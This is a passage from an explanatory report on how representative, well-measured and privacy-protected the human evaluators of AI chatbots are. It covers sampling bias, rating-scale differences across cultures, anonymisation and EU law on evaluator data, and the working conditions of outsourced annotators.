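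Letting people choose their own topics probably made the conversations more like ordinary use. But few of them seem to have tested safety as a result, since participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time. A developer could not use these ratings to predict how the chatbots would handle a suicidal user.

The census weights also make the ranking a prediction for all adults in two countries, including those who don't use chatbots. A company with mostly young customers would have to reweight the results to match its own customers, which it could do because Petrova and colleagues released the data. It would still have to assume that people who work on Prolific have the same preferences as its customers of the same age, ethnicity and politics.

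### Why a larger pool doesn't help

Hiring more raters is an obvious response to an inaccurate prediction, but it won't help much if they come from the same source. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of any sample average:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of everyone's answers, and ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and giving a high answer. If people's answers are unrelated to whether they take part, ρ will be close to zero.

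To derive the formula, let R be 1 for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else, and let G be each person's answer. The sample average is the population average of R × G divided by the average of R, which is f. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. That covariance is the correlation of R and G multiplied by their standard deviations, which are √(f(1 − f)) for R and σ for G. Dividing √(f(1 − f)) by f gives the middle term of the formula.

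Suppose that group B in the example has a million users, including the developer's 300 raters from that group, and that 40% of the million approve. If 60% of the raters approve, ρ is only about 0.007. Even with so weak a correlation, the 300 raters are no more informative than a random sample of six users.

If the developer recruits 30,000 people through the same advertisement and 60% of them also approve, the error is still 20 points. A larger ρ, now about 0.07, offsets the larger f. But the usual margin of error shrinks from about 5.5 points to 0.6, so the developer becomes far more confident in the wrong answer. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

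Even if ρ stayed the same as the sample grew, a small value could make a large sample much less informative. Meng calculates that if ρ averages 0.05, a sample containing half of the population is at most as informative as 400 randomly chosen people. A developer can't calculate ρ from the sample alone, because everyone in it took part, so they need some outside measure of the truth.

Surveys about COVID-19 vaccination could be checked against official figures because governments counted the doses. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, made this comparison for three surveys from early 2021. By May, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse, with about 75,000 responses every two weeks, overestimated it by 14 points.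 A poll by Axios and Ipsos had only about 1,000 responses a week but was off by 4.2 points. Ipsos had recruited its panel from a random sample of postal addresses and given tablets to members who lacked internet access at home.

Household Pulse is the most relevant of the three to AI evaluation because the Census Bureau weighted its results by education, race, age and sex. The remaining error suggests that people who answered differed from people of the same race and education who didn't answer. Bradley and colleagues mention politics and rural residence as possible reasons. People who sign up to rate chatbots for money could easily differ from their demographic peers too.

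Surveys elsewhere had similar errors. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that an Indian survey with a median of 25,000 responses had an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for one with about 2,700. Smaller surveys can also be inaccurate. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that 29 of 34 German surveys differed significantly from the official vaccination rate, with a median error of 9.8 points across all 34.

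### Small groups and repeated ratings

Careful recruitment can reduce selection problems but leaves the problem of small groups. In a pool of 40, about the size of the InstructGPT team, group B's 30% would be 12 people. If each gives one independent judgment and the true approval rate is 0.6, the standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 12) ≈ 0.14

so another 12 people from the same group could easily produce 0.46 or 0.74. Reweighting magnifies this uncertainty because group B now accounts for 80% of the prediction. The standard error of the pool's own average is about 0.06, but for the reweighted prediction it is 0.11.

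Groups shrink quickly when they are defined by several attributes at once. Dividing a pool of 600 evenly by two genders, five age bands and five first languages gives 50 groups of 12. Reducing the standard error to 0.03 in every group would take more than 13,000 raters. Even Petrova and colleagues, who defined each of their 22 groups by country and one other attribute, had only 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons per group. Their 28 chatbots form 378 possible pairs, so each group averaged five to seven comparisons per pair.

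Pollsters have methods that work with less data. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a course for survey researchers, describes two that would suit rater pools. Raking adjusts people's weights until the weighted totals for each attribute match the population, so it doesn't require the population share of every combination of attributes. Multilevel regression and post-stratification estimates each small group's opinion partly from similar groups, then weights the estimates by population shares. According to the course, machine-learning researchers typically make no such corrections.

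Both methods could fail for a group with unusual views. If young Hausa-speaking women dislike an answer that young people, Hausa speakers and women all tend to like, a model that adds up separate effects will predict that they like it too. Petrova and colleagues' model works this way, as it has no adjustments for combinations of age, ethnicity and politics. With only a few people in the group, even a more flexible model would move its estimate towards the average, which is usually sensible but could hide the difference that the bank wanted to find.

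Asking the same 12 people to rate more answers is cheaper than finding new people, but it soon stops helping. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, describe a label as

label = true value + difficulty of the item + annotator's stable tendency + momentary noise

In one example, an annotator who lacks medical knowledge twice labels a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as false, and would probably do so a third time. Repeated ratings from the same person can average out momentary lapses, but averaging out stable tendencies requires more people.

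Suppose that stable differences between people account for 20% of the variation in group B's judgments, and that each rating concerns a different answer. With one rating from each of the 12 people, the standard error is 0.14. With ten each it falls to 0.075, and with 50 each to 0.066. More ratings from the same 12 people could never bring it below 0.063. If 600 people gave one rating each, it would be 0.02, so a developer who treats 600 ratings by 12 people as independent will report a standard error about a third of the correct value.

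*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) points out that when few people label each item, someone with a relevant background is less likely to see it. In OpenAI's 2021 project, three people evaluated each sample, and 6% of evaluators were Black. If OpenAI assigned evaluators at random, about 83% of the samples had no Black evaluator.

Majority voting distorts the averages further. If 60% of a group approves of each answer, a majority of three random members will approve 65% of the time, and a majority of a very large panel will approve almost every time. A developer that keeps only the majority verdicts can't post-stratify, because that requires the individual answers.

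### When the same rating means different things

Meng's formula measures the effect of who takes part, and it applies to people's opinions only if their recorded answers can be trusted. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the vaccination study, objects that this framework does not account for other kinds of survey error. In international pools, one important source of error is that people may use the same rating scale in different ways.

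Comparing scores across cultures requires measurement invariance, which means that people with the same opinion give the same rating, on average, whatever group they belong to. In symbols,

E(rating | opinion, group) = E(rating | opinion)

where E stands for the average. If one culture's raters give 5 out of 5 to an answer they consider good, and another's give 4 and reserve 5 for something extraordinary, the scale is not invariant. A developer that counts only 5s as approval would find a large gap between two groups who agree.

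*A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (2026) gives a likely example. Chinese and English-speaking participants gave similar scores to scenarios in which a technology behaved empathetically, but the Chinese participants gave markedly higher scores when it did not. A poor translation would probably have shifted all the scores. The paper suggests a difference in response style, because earlier research found that Chinese respondents give fewer extreme negative answers than British respondents but use the positive end of the scale about as much. If so, a developer would be wrong to conclude from the averages that Chinese users mind cold answers less. But the two groups were recruited differently, which might also explain the gap.

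One remedy is to standardise each person's ratings by subtracting that person's average and dividing by their standard deviation. Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 from one person and 2, 3 and 4 from another both become −1, 0 and 1. Spanio, Zampini and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music*, using ratings by 361 people in Argentina, Italy and Japan of how sweet, sour or sad AI-generated music sounded. After standardisation, they could no longer detect an overall difference between countries.

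Other differences remained. Listeners in Italy and Japan mostly called the harshest, most dissonant pieces sour, while listeners in Argentina called them bitter. The twelve qualities they rated also clustered differently in each country, so scores for the same word may not have measured quite the same thing. Standardising can't fix that, and it would also erase a real difference in overall approval, because a group that disliked everything a chatbot wrote would have the same average as a group that loved it all.

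Asking people to choose between two answers avoids some problems with scales, but preferences can still differ between countries. Spanio and colleagues also asked listeners to compare music from a standard model with music from a version trained to match tastes. Argentinian and Italian listeners preferred the newer version, but Japanese listeners showed no clear preference. A developer with only Italian raters would have wrongly predicted that Japanese listeners would prefer it too.

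### Survey errors in labelling

Survey researchers group the ways a survey result can go wrong as total survey error. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue in *Position* that much of what is known about these errors applies to labelling. A rater, like a survey respondent, has to understand the question, recall relevant information, form a judgment and fit it to the available options. At any stage, a tired or hurried person may take a shortcut, such as picking the first acceptable option. The comparison is imperfect because raters usually judge many similar items and often stop when they like, whereas a survey ends after a set number of questions.

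Small changes to the task can affect the labels. In an experiment that Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter describe in their course, researchers tried five designs for the same labelling task. The share of tweets that people labelled offensive ranged from 52% to 59%, and the share labelled as hate speech from 27% to 34%. In another study, Beck and colleagues found that annotators were less likely to flag tweets that appeared later in the task. A bank comparing two chatbots using ratings from different developers could mistake effects like these for a difference in quality.

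The table applies the main kinds of survey error to AI evaluators.

| Source of error | Example among AI evaluators | Would a table of demographics reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | People without a computer cannot join the rating platform | Only if it changes a recorded attribute |
| Selection | A supplier offers the work to its fastest raters first | Only if it changes a recorded attribute |
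| Drop-out and removal | Quality checks exclude more men than women | Only with figures from before and after |
| Validity | Raters reward confident answers when the developer wants accurate ones | No |
| Measurement | Raters avoid the ends of the scale, or tire after 50 items | No |
| Choice of items | Nobody rates an answer in Nigerian Pidgin | No |
| Processing | Majority voting discards a minority's answers | No |

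### What developers would have to publish

For an outsider to make a useful prediction, a developer would need to publish much more than its raters' ages and nationalities:

- the population that the raters are supposed to represent
- the number of people and judgments in each group, and in combinations of groups where the numbers allow
- each group's average rating, with a standard error that allows for repeated ratings by the same person
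- how the raters were found, and how many from each group dropped out or failed quality checks
- the exact question, rating scale and instructions, and the method of combining answers
- where the rated answers came from, including their topics and languages and the version of the model
- how well earlier ratings predicted the reactions of real users

Pollsters who follow AAPOR's code already disclose several of these. The last item is the least familiar and possibly the most valuable, because only it directly measures how far raters differ from users in the same group. Meng suggests using ρ values from one election to judge how wrong the polls might be at the next. Similarly, a developer could report that its raters' approval had exceeded users' by 10 to 20 points for the last three models, and the bank could allow for a similar gap.

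The bank's own test of the chatbot could be small. If it invited 100 randomly chosen customers and all took part, the standard error would be about 0.05. If the true approval rate were 0.50, the result would probably fall between 0.40 and 0.60, low enough to cast doubt on the prediction of 0.66. But most of the invited customers would have to accept, because if the bank had to ask 2,000 to find 100 willing, the volunteers might be as unusual as the developer's raters.

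## Privacy: what can be collected and published about evaluators

To predict how a chatbot will do among its customers, a bank would like to see ratings for combinations of groups, such as young women who speak Hausa. But the more finely a developer divides its evaluators, the easier it is to recognise one of them. In a pool the size of the InstructGPT team, a few attributes can make most people unique, even in a table without names.

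### Forty people and five attributes

Suppose a developer publishes one row for each of 40 annotators, giving five attributes but no names. The shares below are invented.

| Attribute | Categories | Share of people in each category | Chance that two people match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age band | 5 | 40%, 30%, 15%, 10%, 5% | 0.285 |
| Gender | 3 | 50%, 45%, 5% | 0.455 |
| Ethnicity | 6 | 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 5%, 5% | 0.260 |
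| Education | 4 | 50%, 30%, 15%, 5% | 0.365 |
| Country of residence | 8 | 40%, 20%, 10%, 10%, and four of 5% | 0.230 |

There are 5 × 3 × 6 × 4 × 8 = 2,880 possible combinations, or 72 for every annotator. That figure exaggerates the problem a little, because people cluster in the common categories. To account for this, the last column gives the chance that two people picked at random fall into the same category, which is the sum of the squared shares. For gender, it is 0.5² + 0.45² + 0.05² = 0.455.

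If the attributes are unrelated, the chance that two people match on all five is the product of the values in that column, about 0.0028. Each annotator has 39 colleagues, so the chance that at least one of them matches is no more than 39 × 0.0028, or 11%. On average, at least 35 of the 40 annotators will have a unique combination. The most common combination covers only 1.6% of people, which is less than one person in a pool of 40.

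Real attributes are related, since people in one country often share an ethnicity. But even if country determined ethnicity completely, at least 23 of the 40 would still be unique on average.

A unique row doesn't identify anyone by itself. A row for a Kenyan woman in her thirties with a degree fits many people outside the pool, so a stranger would learn little from it. But a former colleague who knows that she rated answers for this developer could pick out her row and read the rest of it, which might include her religion or politics. In a dataset like PRISM, which links each participant's survey to their ratings, the colleague could also see what she thought of particular answers.

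### k-anonymity and its blind spot

The usual privacy test for a table of annotator demographics is k-anonymity, which Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney proposed in 1998. A table is k-anonymous if at least k people share every combination of identifying attributes that appears in it. With k = 5, each annotator has the same identifying attributes as at least four others.

Forty people can fill at most eight combinations with five people in each. The developer would therefore have to reduce its 2,880 possible combinations to something like two age bands, two genders and two regions, and even that would work only if people were spread evenly among them.

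The test also misses a problem that arises when everyone in a group shares a sensitive attribute. *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the 16 people who labelled its toxic prompts. All 16 were men, had training in machine learning and came from the same country, which the paper does not name. On those attributes k is 16, a very good score for such a small pool. But anyone who knows that a particular person took part also knows all of this about him, because it is true of everyone in the group.

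Being known as a man with machine-learning training is unlikely to harm anyone. But if the shared attribute were religion, k would still be 16, and an acquaintance of any annotator could be certain of his religion without working out which row was his. If the authorities in his country persecuted that religion, the table could put him in danger.

A stricter test, l-diversity, requires every group to contain at least l different values of the sensitive attribute. This helps when a developer can regroup people so that each group is mixed, but if the whole pool has one religion, the only real protection is to leave religion out. Nearly uniform groups have much the same problem, because if 15 of a group's 16 members shared a religion, someone who guessed that religion for each member would be right 94% of the time.

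Kou and colleagues were more cautious and withheld the annotators' country, but this seems to have protected the annotators very little. All 16 came from the same place, and the researchers' own affiliations, all in China or Japan, are a strong hint as to where. Withholding the country also makes the labels harder to interpret. The researchers defend their uniform pool by arguing that the task was objective, so gender and region would hardly matter. Yet the final labels for a question about whether the singer Cardi B had been a stripper include "hateful or violent content" and "illegal activity", and another panel could easily have disagreed with them.

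Kunilovskaya and colleagues' audit of annotation reporting used 12 annotators: two professors, two postdoctoral researchers, six PhD students and two master's students. Some were also co-authors, and the paper names all 13 of its authors. A reader could probably identify the professors by checking a few university web pages.

This description does far worse on the k-anonymity test than the toxicity paper, since its smallest groups have only two members. In practice it is harmless, because academic ranks are public anyway and the co-authors chose to put their names on the work. Adding religion, however, would expose people in groups of two, and a master's student might find it hard to refuse a professor who asked about it.

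### What each safeguard costs

Developers can publish less than a full table in several ways. The earlier hypothetical example, in which a developer hired 60 raters in London to test a chatbot for a bank in Lagos, shows what readers would lose with each.

| Safeguard | Example | Cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse categories | "Nigerian languages: 14" replaces Yoruba 9, Igbo 5 and Hausa 0 | It can't see that nobody has Hausa as a first language |
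| Minimum cell size | Any count from 1 to 4 becomes "under 5" | It can't tell one person from four |
| Separate table for each attribute | Age in one table, first language in another | It can't tell whether any Yoruba speakers are over 45 |
| Added noise | The Igbo count appears as 3 or 7 | It can't rely on small counts |
| Access on request | The bank signs an agreement before seeing combinations | It has to wait, and the developer may refuse |
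| "Prefer not to say" | Two raters don't disclose their gender | It can't tell who is missing, or why |

A minimum cell size doesn't protect a small count if readers can work it out from the other figures. The pool has 31 women, 27 men and two people who did not disclose their gender. If the developer replaces the 2 with "under 5" but publishes the total of 60, any reader can recover it by subtraction. The developer therefore has to hide a second figure, such as the number of men, even though that count is large enough to publish. Zeros are usually safe to show, and the zero for Hausa is one of the most useful entries in the table.

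Subtraction can also reveal a person's attributes when tables are published more than once. Suppose the developer publishes its tables in April, one rater leaves, and it publishes them again in May with the remaining 59. Subtracting the May counts from the April counts gives the age band, gender, ethnicity and first language of the person who left, even though each attribute has its own table. A developer that often updates its model, along with its description of the raters, should expect this problem.

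Noise can prevent it. Differential privacy is a rule for deciding how much noise to add. It requires that including or leaving out any one person changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε gives more protection. For a table that puts each person in one category, it is enough to add to every count a random number from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, with a standard deviation of

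√2 / ε

With ε = 1, the standard deviation of the noise is about 1.4 people. But the five tables describe the same people, so the developer has to divide that ε among them. At ε = 0.2 per table, the standard deviation rises to about seven, and the count of five Igbo speakers could be published as 12 or minus 2. The same noise would hardly matter in Meta's Community Alignment dataset, where seven people are about 1% of an average country's participants. Small pools therefore have to rely on cruder methods than adding noise.

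Sony combined several safeguards for the annotators of FHIBE, its image dataset. According to Hutiri and Hoag, it recorded age in three bands and let annotators decline to give their pronouns. It releases country of residence only as totals or on request, and stores names and email addresses separately from demographic information. Hutiri and Hoag consider the risk of re-identification very low for anyone without access to internal documents.

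Crowdworkers can also withdraw their consent later. Sony then removes their personal information but keeps the outlines and other annotations they drew. This is a reasonable compromise, since deleting the annotations would damage the dataset. Over time, though, more of the annotations may come from people whose personal information is no longer on record.

Letting evaluators decline to answer has a similar drawback. If the people with the most to fear from exposure are the most likely to decline, the table will undercount the groups that readers may most want to know about. The option still seems worth offering, because people who can't decline may lie, and readers can at least see when an answer is missing.

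With a pool of 60 evaluators, a developer could sensibly publish a separate table for each characteristic, using fairly broad categories, and show combinations of characteristics only to customers who agree not to try to identify anyone. Sony imposes such a condition on users of FHIBE to protect the people in the photographs. A contract gives the developer some control over who sees the details, though it can't undo a leak.

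### Consent under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 9 forbids processing special category data unless an exception applies. These data include ethnicity, religion, political opinions, health, sexual orientation and biometric data used to identify someone. Age, gender and nationality are ordinary personal data, which the GDPR regulates less strictly.

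First language is not on Article 9's list, but it can reveal ethnicity, as a Nigerian rater's answer of "Igbo" usually would. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about publishing the names of officials' partners, that Article 9 also covers information that reveals a sensitive characteristic indirectly. A developer could lower this risk by asking instead which languages a rater reads well. The answers would also be more useful to the bank, because many people read a language that isn't their first.

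The GDPR doesn't cover anonymous information. Most published totals would qualify as anonymous if the groups are large enough. A survey without names may not, because a manager who knows the 40 people in a pool of evaluators could recognise most of them from five answers. A supplier that collects answers under people's names is processing personal data even if it passes only totals to the developer.

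The obvious exception to rely on is explicit consent, which must be freely given. A person must be able to refuse or withdraw consent without suffering for it. European data protection authorities doubt that employees can usually do this, because employers have too much power over them. Freelancers may be in an even weaker position, because a platform can stop offering them tasks without having to dismiss them.

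Raters who depend on the work and have heard about low pay and suspended accounts may not feel free to leave a question about religion blank. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Carrer, 2026) describes a study based on 35 interviews with European workers on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI where freelancers write prompts and rank chatbot answers. Their average income was about €1,200 a month, roughly 30% below the cost of living. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes an Outlier worker in India who was waiting for about $20 to $30 when the platform suspended their account for an alleged policy breach. The worker never received the money. Neither case involved a demographic survey.

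For FHIBE, Sony required crowdworkers to give demographic information to take part, but did not require it of its suppliers' employees. The people with less secure work therefore had less choice about disclosing their ancestry. It is doubtful that agreeing to such a condition would count as free consent for a crowdworker living in the EU.

A developer can make consent more convincing by separating the survey from the work. An outside researcher could run it after the project has ended, pay everyone for their time whether or not they answer, and never tell the platform who took part. This separation makes it harder to link evaluators' backgrounds to their ratings, though the researcher could link them and report only the results.

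Article 9 also allows some processing for research and statistics where EU or national law provides for it, but a company preparing a commercial product may struggle to qualify. British law, which applies to the London supplier, has kept Article 9 and adds an exception for monitoring equality of opportunity or treatment. That exception would fit a check on whether Black raters get less work or lower pay than White raters, but it fits less well with a study of whether the two groups prefer different answers.

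### The bias exception in the AI Act

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes its own exception for providers of high-risk systems, who may process special category data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The text doesn't limit whose data a provider may use, so the exception could arguably cover evaluators' data.

A company that trains software to rank job applicants, using recruiters' opinions of old CVs, might suspect that recruiters from one ethnic group mark down applicants from another. It could argue that it needs to know the recruiters' ethnicity to find out. A regulator might reply that the company could compare the scores of applicants from different groups and correct any unfair gap without knowing anything about the recruiters. The regulator would often be right, so "strictly necessary" is a difficult standard to meet for evaluators'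 data.

The exception's conditions create more obstacles. The provider has to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It may not give other parties access to the sensitive data, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. An internal audit could satisfy these conditions, but a public table with one row per recruiter could not. The conditions are also awkward for a company whose annotators work for a supplier, since one of the two would have to pass the data to the other.

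Most chatbots are not high-risk systems, so the exception as worded in 2024 would not help their developers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the exception to a new Article 4a and extending it to other AI systems and models, while keeping the conditions on access and deletion. The Act's current consolidated text contains the wording in force. The proposed exception was meant for detecting bias and would not give developers general permission to publish their evaluators' backgrounds.

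### Limits on platforms

The EU Platform Work Directive covers people who get work through an app or website, whether as employees or freelancers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. It applies to work done in the EU even if the platform is based elsewhere, so a platform in San Francisco with raters in Vienna would probably fall under it. The Nigerian-born annotator in London would not, because the United Kingdom has left the EU.

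The directive bars platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to collect data while a person is neither working nor offering to work, or to process private conversations or information about a person's emotional state. Platforms also may not use these systems to process personal data to infer ethnicity, migration status, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation.

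Asking raters a voluntary question about their ethnicity is different from inferring it, because the rater supplies the answer. But the directive forbids platforms from filling in missing answers by running software over names or selfies.

The directive's introductory recitals go further on consent than the usual reading of the GDPR. They advise platforms not to rely on workers' consent to process their data, because many workers cannot refuse without harming their relationship with the platform. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding by themselves. Still, a regulator is likely to quote them if a platform plans to base an ethnicity survey on consent.

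### Choosing people by background

A developer that wants a balanced pool may also have to choose people by background, which can break anti-discrimination law. EU law forbids discrimination based on ethnicity, religion, age, disability or sexual orientation in access to employment and self-employment. An employer may require a particular characteristic only if the work genuinely demands it and the requirement is proportionate.

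Hiring people who read Hausa to check answers in Hausa should cause little difficulty, because the work requires that skill. Hiring only ethnic Hausa people would need a much better justification. A developer might argue that it wants to know what offends Hausa people and only they can tell it. The argument is more convincing for the role Coyne calls evidence than for extension, where annotators only apply the company's own standard.

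Selecting evaluators by race is especially risky under American law. The main federal law on employment discrimination lets employers require a particular sex, religion or national origin in rare cases where the job demands it, but it has no such exception for race. That law protects employees, not freelancers, but an older law against racial discrimination in contracts can apply to freelancers too.

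Research studies often fill fixed quotas, as Rastogi and colleagues did for DIVE, and have to turn people away once their group is full. A half-hour paid survey is less clearly work in the legal sense than months of rating on a platform. A company with a long-term workforce would be safer recruiting widely, testing for the languages and knowledge it needs, and then asking raters to volunteer their backgrounds, but it might not get enough people in every group.

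### The complaints against Outlier

On 27 October 2026 the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints against Scale AI over its Outlier platform, each on behalf of one worker. Scale has no main office in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead, and noyb filed each complaint in the country where the worker lives (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*). Two complaints went to Austria and one each to France, Italy and the Netherlands.

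Tracking is one of three practices the allegations concern. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) calls it invasive workplace surveillance, and the complaints name advertising and analytics tools from companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) gives details from two of the filings. A Dutch worker's record of network traffic on 22 May 2026 showed connections to seven services, including LinkedIn and Google. The French complaint alleges that one tool, Fullstory, logged cursor activity and keyboard input.

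The complaints also allege that the company Persona ran repeated identity checks, which they describe as biometric. Popular AI (2026) reports in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* that these checks allegedly involve images of government identity documents and video of the worker's face. The remaining allegation is that four workers asked Scale for the personal data it held about them and received no answer.

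Scale told Reuters on 28 October that the allegations were "unfounded and inaccurate", and that it discloses its practices to workers and requires their consent. It said the reasons for its checks include fraud prevention, client confidentiality and accurate payment. It also said that it does not sell workers' personal data or use the data to train customers' models. By early November no regulator had ruled on the complaints.

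Scale's statement about consent does not fit all of its monitoring. On some projects, Outlier uses a separate tool that takes a screenshot of the worker's screen about once a minute. Popular AI points out that Outlier's notice for this tool gives the company's legitimate interests, and expressly not consent, as the legal basis under the GDPR. Workers can refuse, but then they can't start or continue paid sessions on those projects. Legitimate interests can be a lawful basis for collecting ordinary personal data, but a survey of ethnicity or religion also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9.

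None of the five complaints is about a demographic survey. A tracker records what someone does on a page, and an identity check is meant to confirm that the right person is using the account. A bank in Lagos could not learn from either whether anyone in the pool reads Pidgin. Even if regulators find against Scale on every point, they will not have decided whether a developer may publish that nine of its 60 raters speak Yoruba.

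The practices affect how safe such a survey would be. A passport gives a person's name, date of birth, sex, nationality and usually place of birth, so a platform that holds passport images could use them to identify people in a supposedly anonymous table. It might also take nationality from the passports instead of surveying raters, but the GDPR generally requires a separate justification for reusing data in this way. A rater whose request goes unanswered can't see the platform's record, and so can't correct a wrong ethnicity or find out who else has received it.

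Privacy is also a weaker excuse for not publishing evaluator demographics when a company already collects this much about its workers. A platform that holds images of a worker's face and passport adds very little risk by publishing that 200 of its raters live in Kenya.

### Who takes the risk

A serious objection to collecting sensitive information from evaluators at all is that they bear the risk while others benefit. The developer gets a better product and a reputation for openness, researchers get data, and customers can choose more wisely. Evaluators get the same pay as before and a small chance of exposure, which could mean harassment or the loss of another job. In Nigeria, where same-sex relationships are a crime, a record of someone's sexual orientation could lead to prosecution.

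The objection is hardest to answer when the attribute is related to how people rate. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, LGBTQ+ raters were more likely than others to call a post toxic, so a developer has good reason to ask whether its pool includes any. But that information is also what could do some of them the most harm.

Records can also benefit workers. Without a record of gender, nobody would know that the quality checks in DICES removed more men than women. In the study that Carrer describes, workers gave details of their education and where they lived to independent researchers who were studying their conditions. The researchers used this information to argue that Outlier underpays qualified people in expensive countries. A record that only the platform and its customers can see would help workers much less.

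Evaluators may also benefit from this documentation if they belong to communities that AI systems serve badly. A Hausa-speaking rater may well want a chatbot that works in Hausa. But the only Hausa speaker in a pool of 60 would bear the whole risk of being recognised for a benefit shared with millions of other people. Extra pay for answering would partly compensate the rater, but it would also put more pressure on people who need the money.

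A more convincing reply is that developers can avoid most of the risk. For a general-purpose chatbot, the most useful details are often which languages the raters read, which countries they have lived in and what they know about the subject. Publishing totals for these would expose few people if the developer combined very small groups. Religion and sexual orientation are much more dangerous to record, and the rating studies give little reason to collect them for every task. A developer with a specific question about them could ask an independent researcher to run a voluntary study, publish the result and delete the individual answers.

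Raters should also have some say in what a table reveals, since they would face the consequences. The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to seek the views of workers and their representatives when assessing the risks of processing data with automated systems. A developer could similarly show raters a draft of any description of its pool before publishing it and ask whether they recognise anyone.

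## Outsourced workforces and AI judges

A developer may be unable to describe the people who evaluate its models, because other companies often recruit and pay them and keep their details. Some ratings may also come from a language model, which has no age, nationality or first language.

### From the developer to the worker

A developer that needs 10,000 comparisons of chatbot answers might order them from a vendor such as Scale AI, specifying the task, the languages and any required qualifications. The vendor offers the work to freelancers on a platform, which it may own, as Scale owns Outlier. The platform may find those freelancers through a separate recruitment firm. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the middlemen that supply workers to companies such as OpenAI and Meta.

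*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, includes an account by a worker with the pseudonym Katya. A LinkedIn advertisement from Crossing Hurdles led her to Mercor, and she applied some weeks later. An AI interviewer asked about her CV. Mercor then required a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer. On her first project, several hundred people were writing prompts, ideal answers and criteria for judging answers. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client", so she never learned whose model she was training.

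In a chain like this, each company probably knows less about the worker than the one below it.

| Party | What it is likely to know about the worker |
|---|---|
| Platform | Name, CV, payment details, results of any checks, and a log of the work |
| Vendor | The same if it owns the platform; otherwise perhaps an ID number and test scores |
| Developer | The ratings, plus any totals or qualifications that its contract requires |

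None of them needs to know the worker's first language or where she grew up to pay her or check her work. A developer can include such questions in its contract, as Sony did for its image dataset, but it has to think of them before the work starts.

Secrecy also limits what outside researchers can find out. If workers don't know whose model they rated, researchers can survey them to describe the workforce in general, but a bank in Lagos can't learn from that survey who rated its chatbot.

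### Who does the work

AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports on data workers in the United States, using 160 survey responses and 15 interviews. AWU-CWA is a union for workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity is an advocacy group. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for time without tasks.

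Two other findings bear more directly on rating quality. About 87% of respondents regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. More than half of those with a set time for each task thought it was often too short for accurate work. Even raters with the right background may therefore have had little chance to use it.

The percentages may be too high for the workforce as a whole. Respondents volunteered by filling in a web form, the *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, and a union's survey probably attracts people with complaints. They also do different kinds of AI work, and some rate search results instead of chatbots. The survey doesn't cover countries such as Venezuela, Nigeria, India and the Philippines, where much of the global workforce lives.

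The Data Workers' Inquiry covers some of those countries through case studies. Nineteen workers in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany investigated their own workplaces with their colleagues and presented the results in reports, films and comics. These case studies can't be used to calculate percentages, but they include details that a table would miss. One report, by Roukaya al-Hammada, is about Syrian refugees who annotate data in Lebanon. A developer that recorded only country of residence would list them as workers in Lebanon and have no record that they grew up in Syria.

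Another of the inquiry's reports, by Mophat Okinyi, is about Remotasks, a platform that closed thousands of accounts in African countries in March 2024. A developer that relied on Remotasks for African raters could have lost many of them within weeks, while its published description of the rater pool stayed the same.

Individual projects can end just as suddenly. Mercor paused Katya's project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. It then offered her a different job, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes after she signed the contract. The new task was to judge a chatbot's tone and how well it followed instructions in conversations with users, most of whom seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. Katya had previously worked in journalism and marketing. Anyone interpreting her ratings would want to know whether she was familiar with how people in those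 countries use English.

Turnover can make even an honest survey misleading. If a project has places for 100 raters and half of them leave and are replaced each month, 350 people will have worked on it by the end of six months. A survey in the last month can reach only 100 of them, or 29%. A developer that wanted to describe everyone whose judgments it used would have to collect background information when each person starts.

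### Profiles that may be wrong

Much of a rater's profile is self-reported. Platforms offer some tasks only to people with a particular language, location or degree, so someone who needs work has a reason to claim one they don't have. Someone in a country where a platform has closed accounts also has a reason to rent an account from a person elsewhere. The developer might then record a rater in Nairobi as Canadian. It is hard to measure how often this happens because the people involved want to hide it.

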